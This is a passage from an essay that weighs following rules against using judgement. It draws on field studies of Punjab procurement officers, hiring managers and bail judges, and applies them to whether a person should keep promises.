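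Rules can also do harm by requiring someone else's permission. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, on the officers who buy goods for public bodies and the monitors who check their purchases. The researchers varied how much authority each group had and studied how this affected the officers' performance and response to incentives. VoxDev's article on the experiment, *Autonomy*, concludes that in many places checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good. It recommends giving officers more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards.

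Checking for corruption can cost more than it saves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that officers make 100 purchases of 1,000 rupees each, and that monitors stop five inflated bills, saving 200 rupees on each. The checks save 1,000 rupees in total, but if sellers charge 3 per cent more because they have to wait for approval, the checks also cost 3,000 rupees.

This experiment mainly tests how well officers do across their choices, but it comes closer than the others to testing what is best for a community, because it changed how two groups shared authority. It still couldn't capture every effect of adopting the change across the whole government. VoxDev points out that greater autonomy might attract dishonest officers, and that giving monitors less power might draw a different and better sort of people to that job. Such effects would appear only after people had chosen their careers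 with the new rules in mind.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people overrode or had to follow | What that rule was based on | Results when people used their own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | A test grade | How earlier workers had performed | Workers left sooner |
| Angelova and colleagues | A risk score | What earlier defendants had done | More misconduct under 90 per cent of judges, less under 10 per cent |
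| Duflo and colleagues | Random inspections | Nothing about the plants | Three times the reduction in pollution per inspection, in simulations |
| Bandiera and colleagues | Approval by a monitor | The monitor's judgement | Probably better than checks in advance |

The main difference seems to be how much information each rule used. The test grade and the risk score already used much of what predicts a good worker or a risky defendant, so managers and judges could improve on them only by noticing something else that mattered, and most of what they noticed didn't. The lottery used no information about the plants, so even weak hunches improved on it.

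Skill also matters, among doctors as well as judges. Angelova and colleagues cite research which found that when doctors departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat, they usually had no measurable justification. They also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines about medication, perhaps because they know more. A guideline may be right for most patients but too blunt for those with a doctor in the family.

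Incentives can lead people to follow or break a rule for reasons that have little to do with the objective. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so others had to deal with the consequences of their mistakes. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent, perhaps because judges face less blame when things go wrong if they followed a recommendation.

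More pressure doesn't necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to their old habits. An audit after each purchase seems more promising, since it gives officers a reason to care about the result as well as the procedure. It resembles Schauer's proposal to excuse justified breaches and punish mistaken ones, and it would have the same weakness if auditors were reluctant to punish honest errors.

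None of the studies reports how often breaking the rule would have been better, so we can't work out the reliability ratio these people needed. The inspectors probably needed only a low one, because missing an extreme polluter does much more damage than wasting an afternoon on a visit.

### From workplace rules to consciences

A rule about promises falls between the risk score and the lottery. If Mill was right, it reflects a lot of experience of what happens when people break their word. But nobody has systematically checked it against results, the way the designers of the bail formula checked theirs, and it may be out of date without anyone having noticed.

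Ruth is also worse placed than a judge to know when to break the rule. The bail judges had a single objective set by law and handled about 600 cases each on average, yet the more experienced ones were no better at picking exceptions. Ruth has to weigh everyone's well-being, meets perhaps ten real exceptions in several years, and may never find out whether she was right about them. Her judgement is probably not much more reliable than theirs, although she knows Paul better than a judge knows a defendant.

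Breaking a moral rule, however, has effects that these studies barely measure. A manager who ignores a test grade breaks no promise and probably feels no guilt, and the applicants haven't planned their lives around his following it. Workplace studies may therefore understate the case for keeping promises, though they also leave out the effort of teaching children to keep them.

No study compares whole moral codes, so the third meaning of "doing worse", for a community, is almost untested. A proper experiment would raise children in some towns to keep promises unless doing so would be disastrous, and children in other towns to break promises whenever this would do slightly more good, then compare the towns once the children had grown up. Measuring how rule-breaking spreads among people watching circles on a screen is a poor substitute. Nobody has measured how much a more permissive code would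 reduce trust, although the comparison of codes in Ruth's community depended on it.
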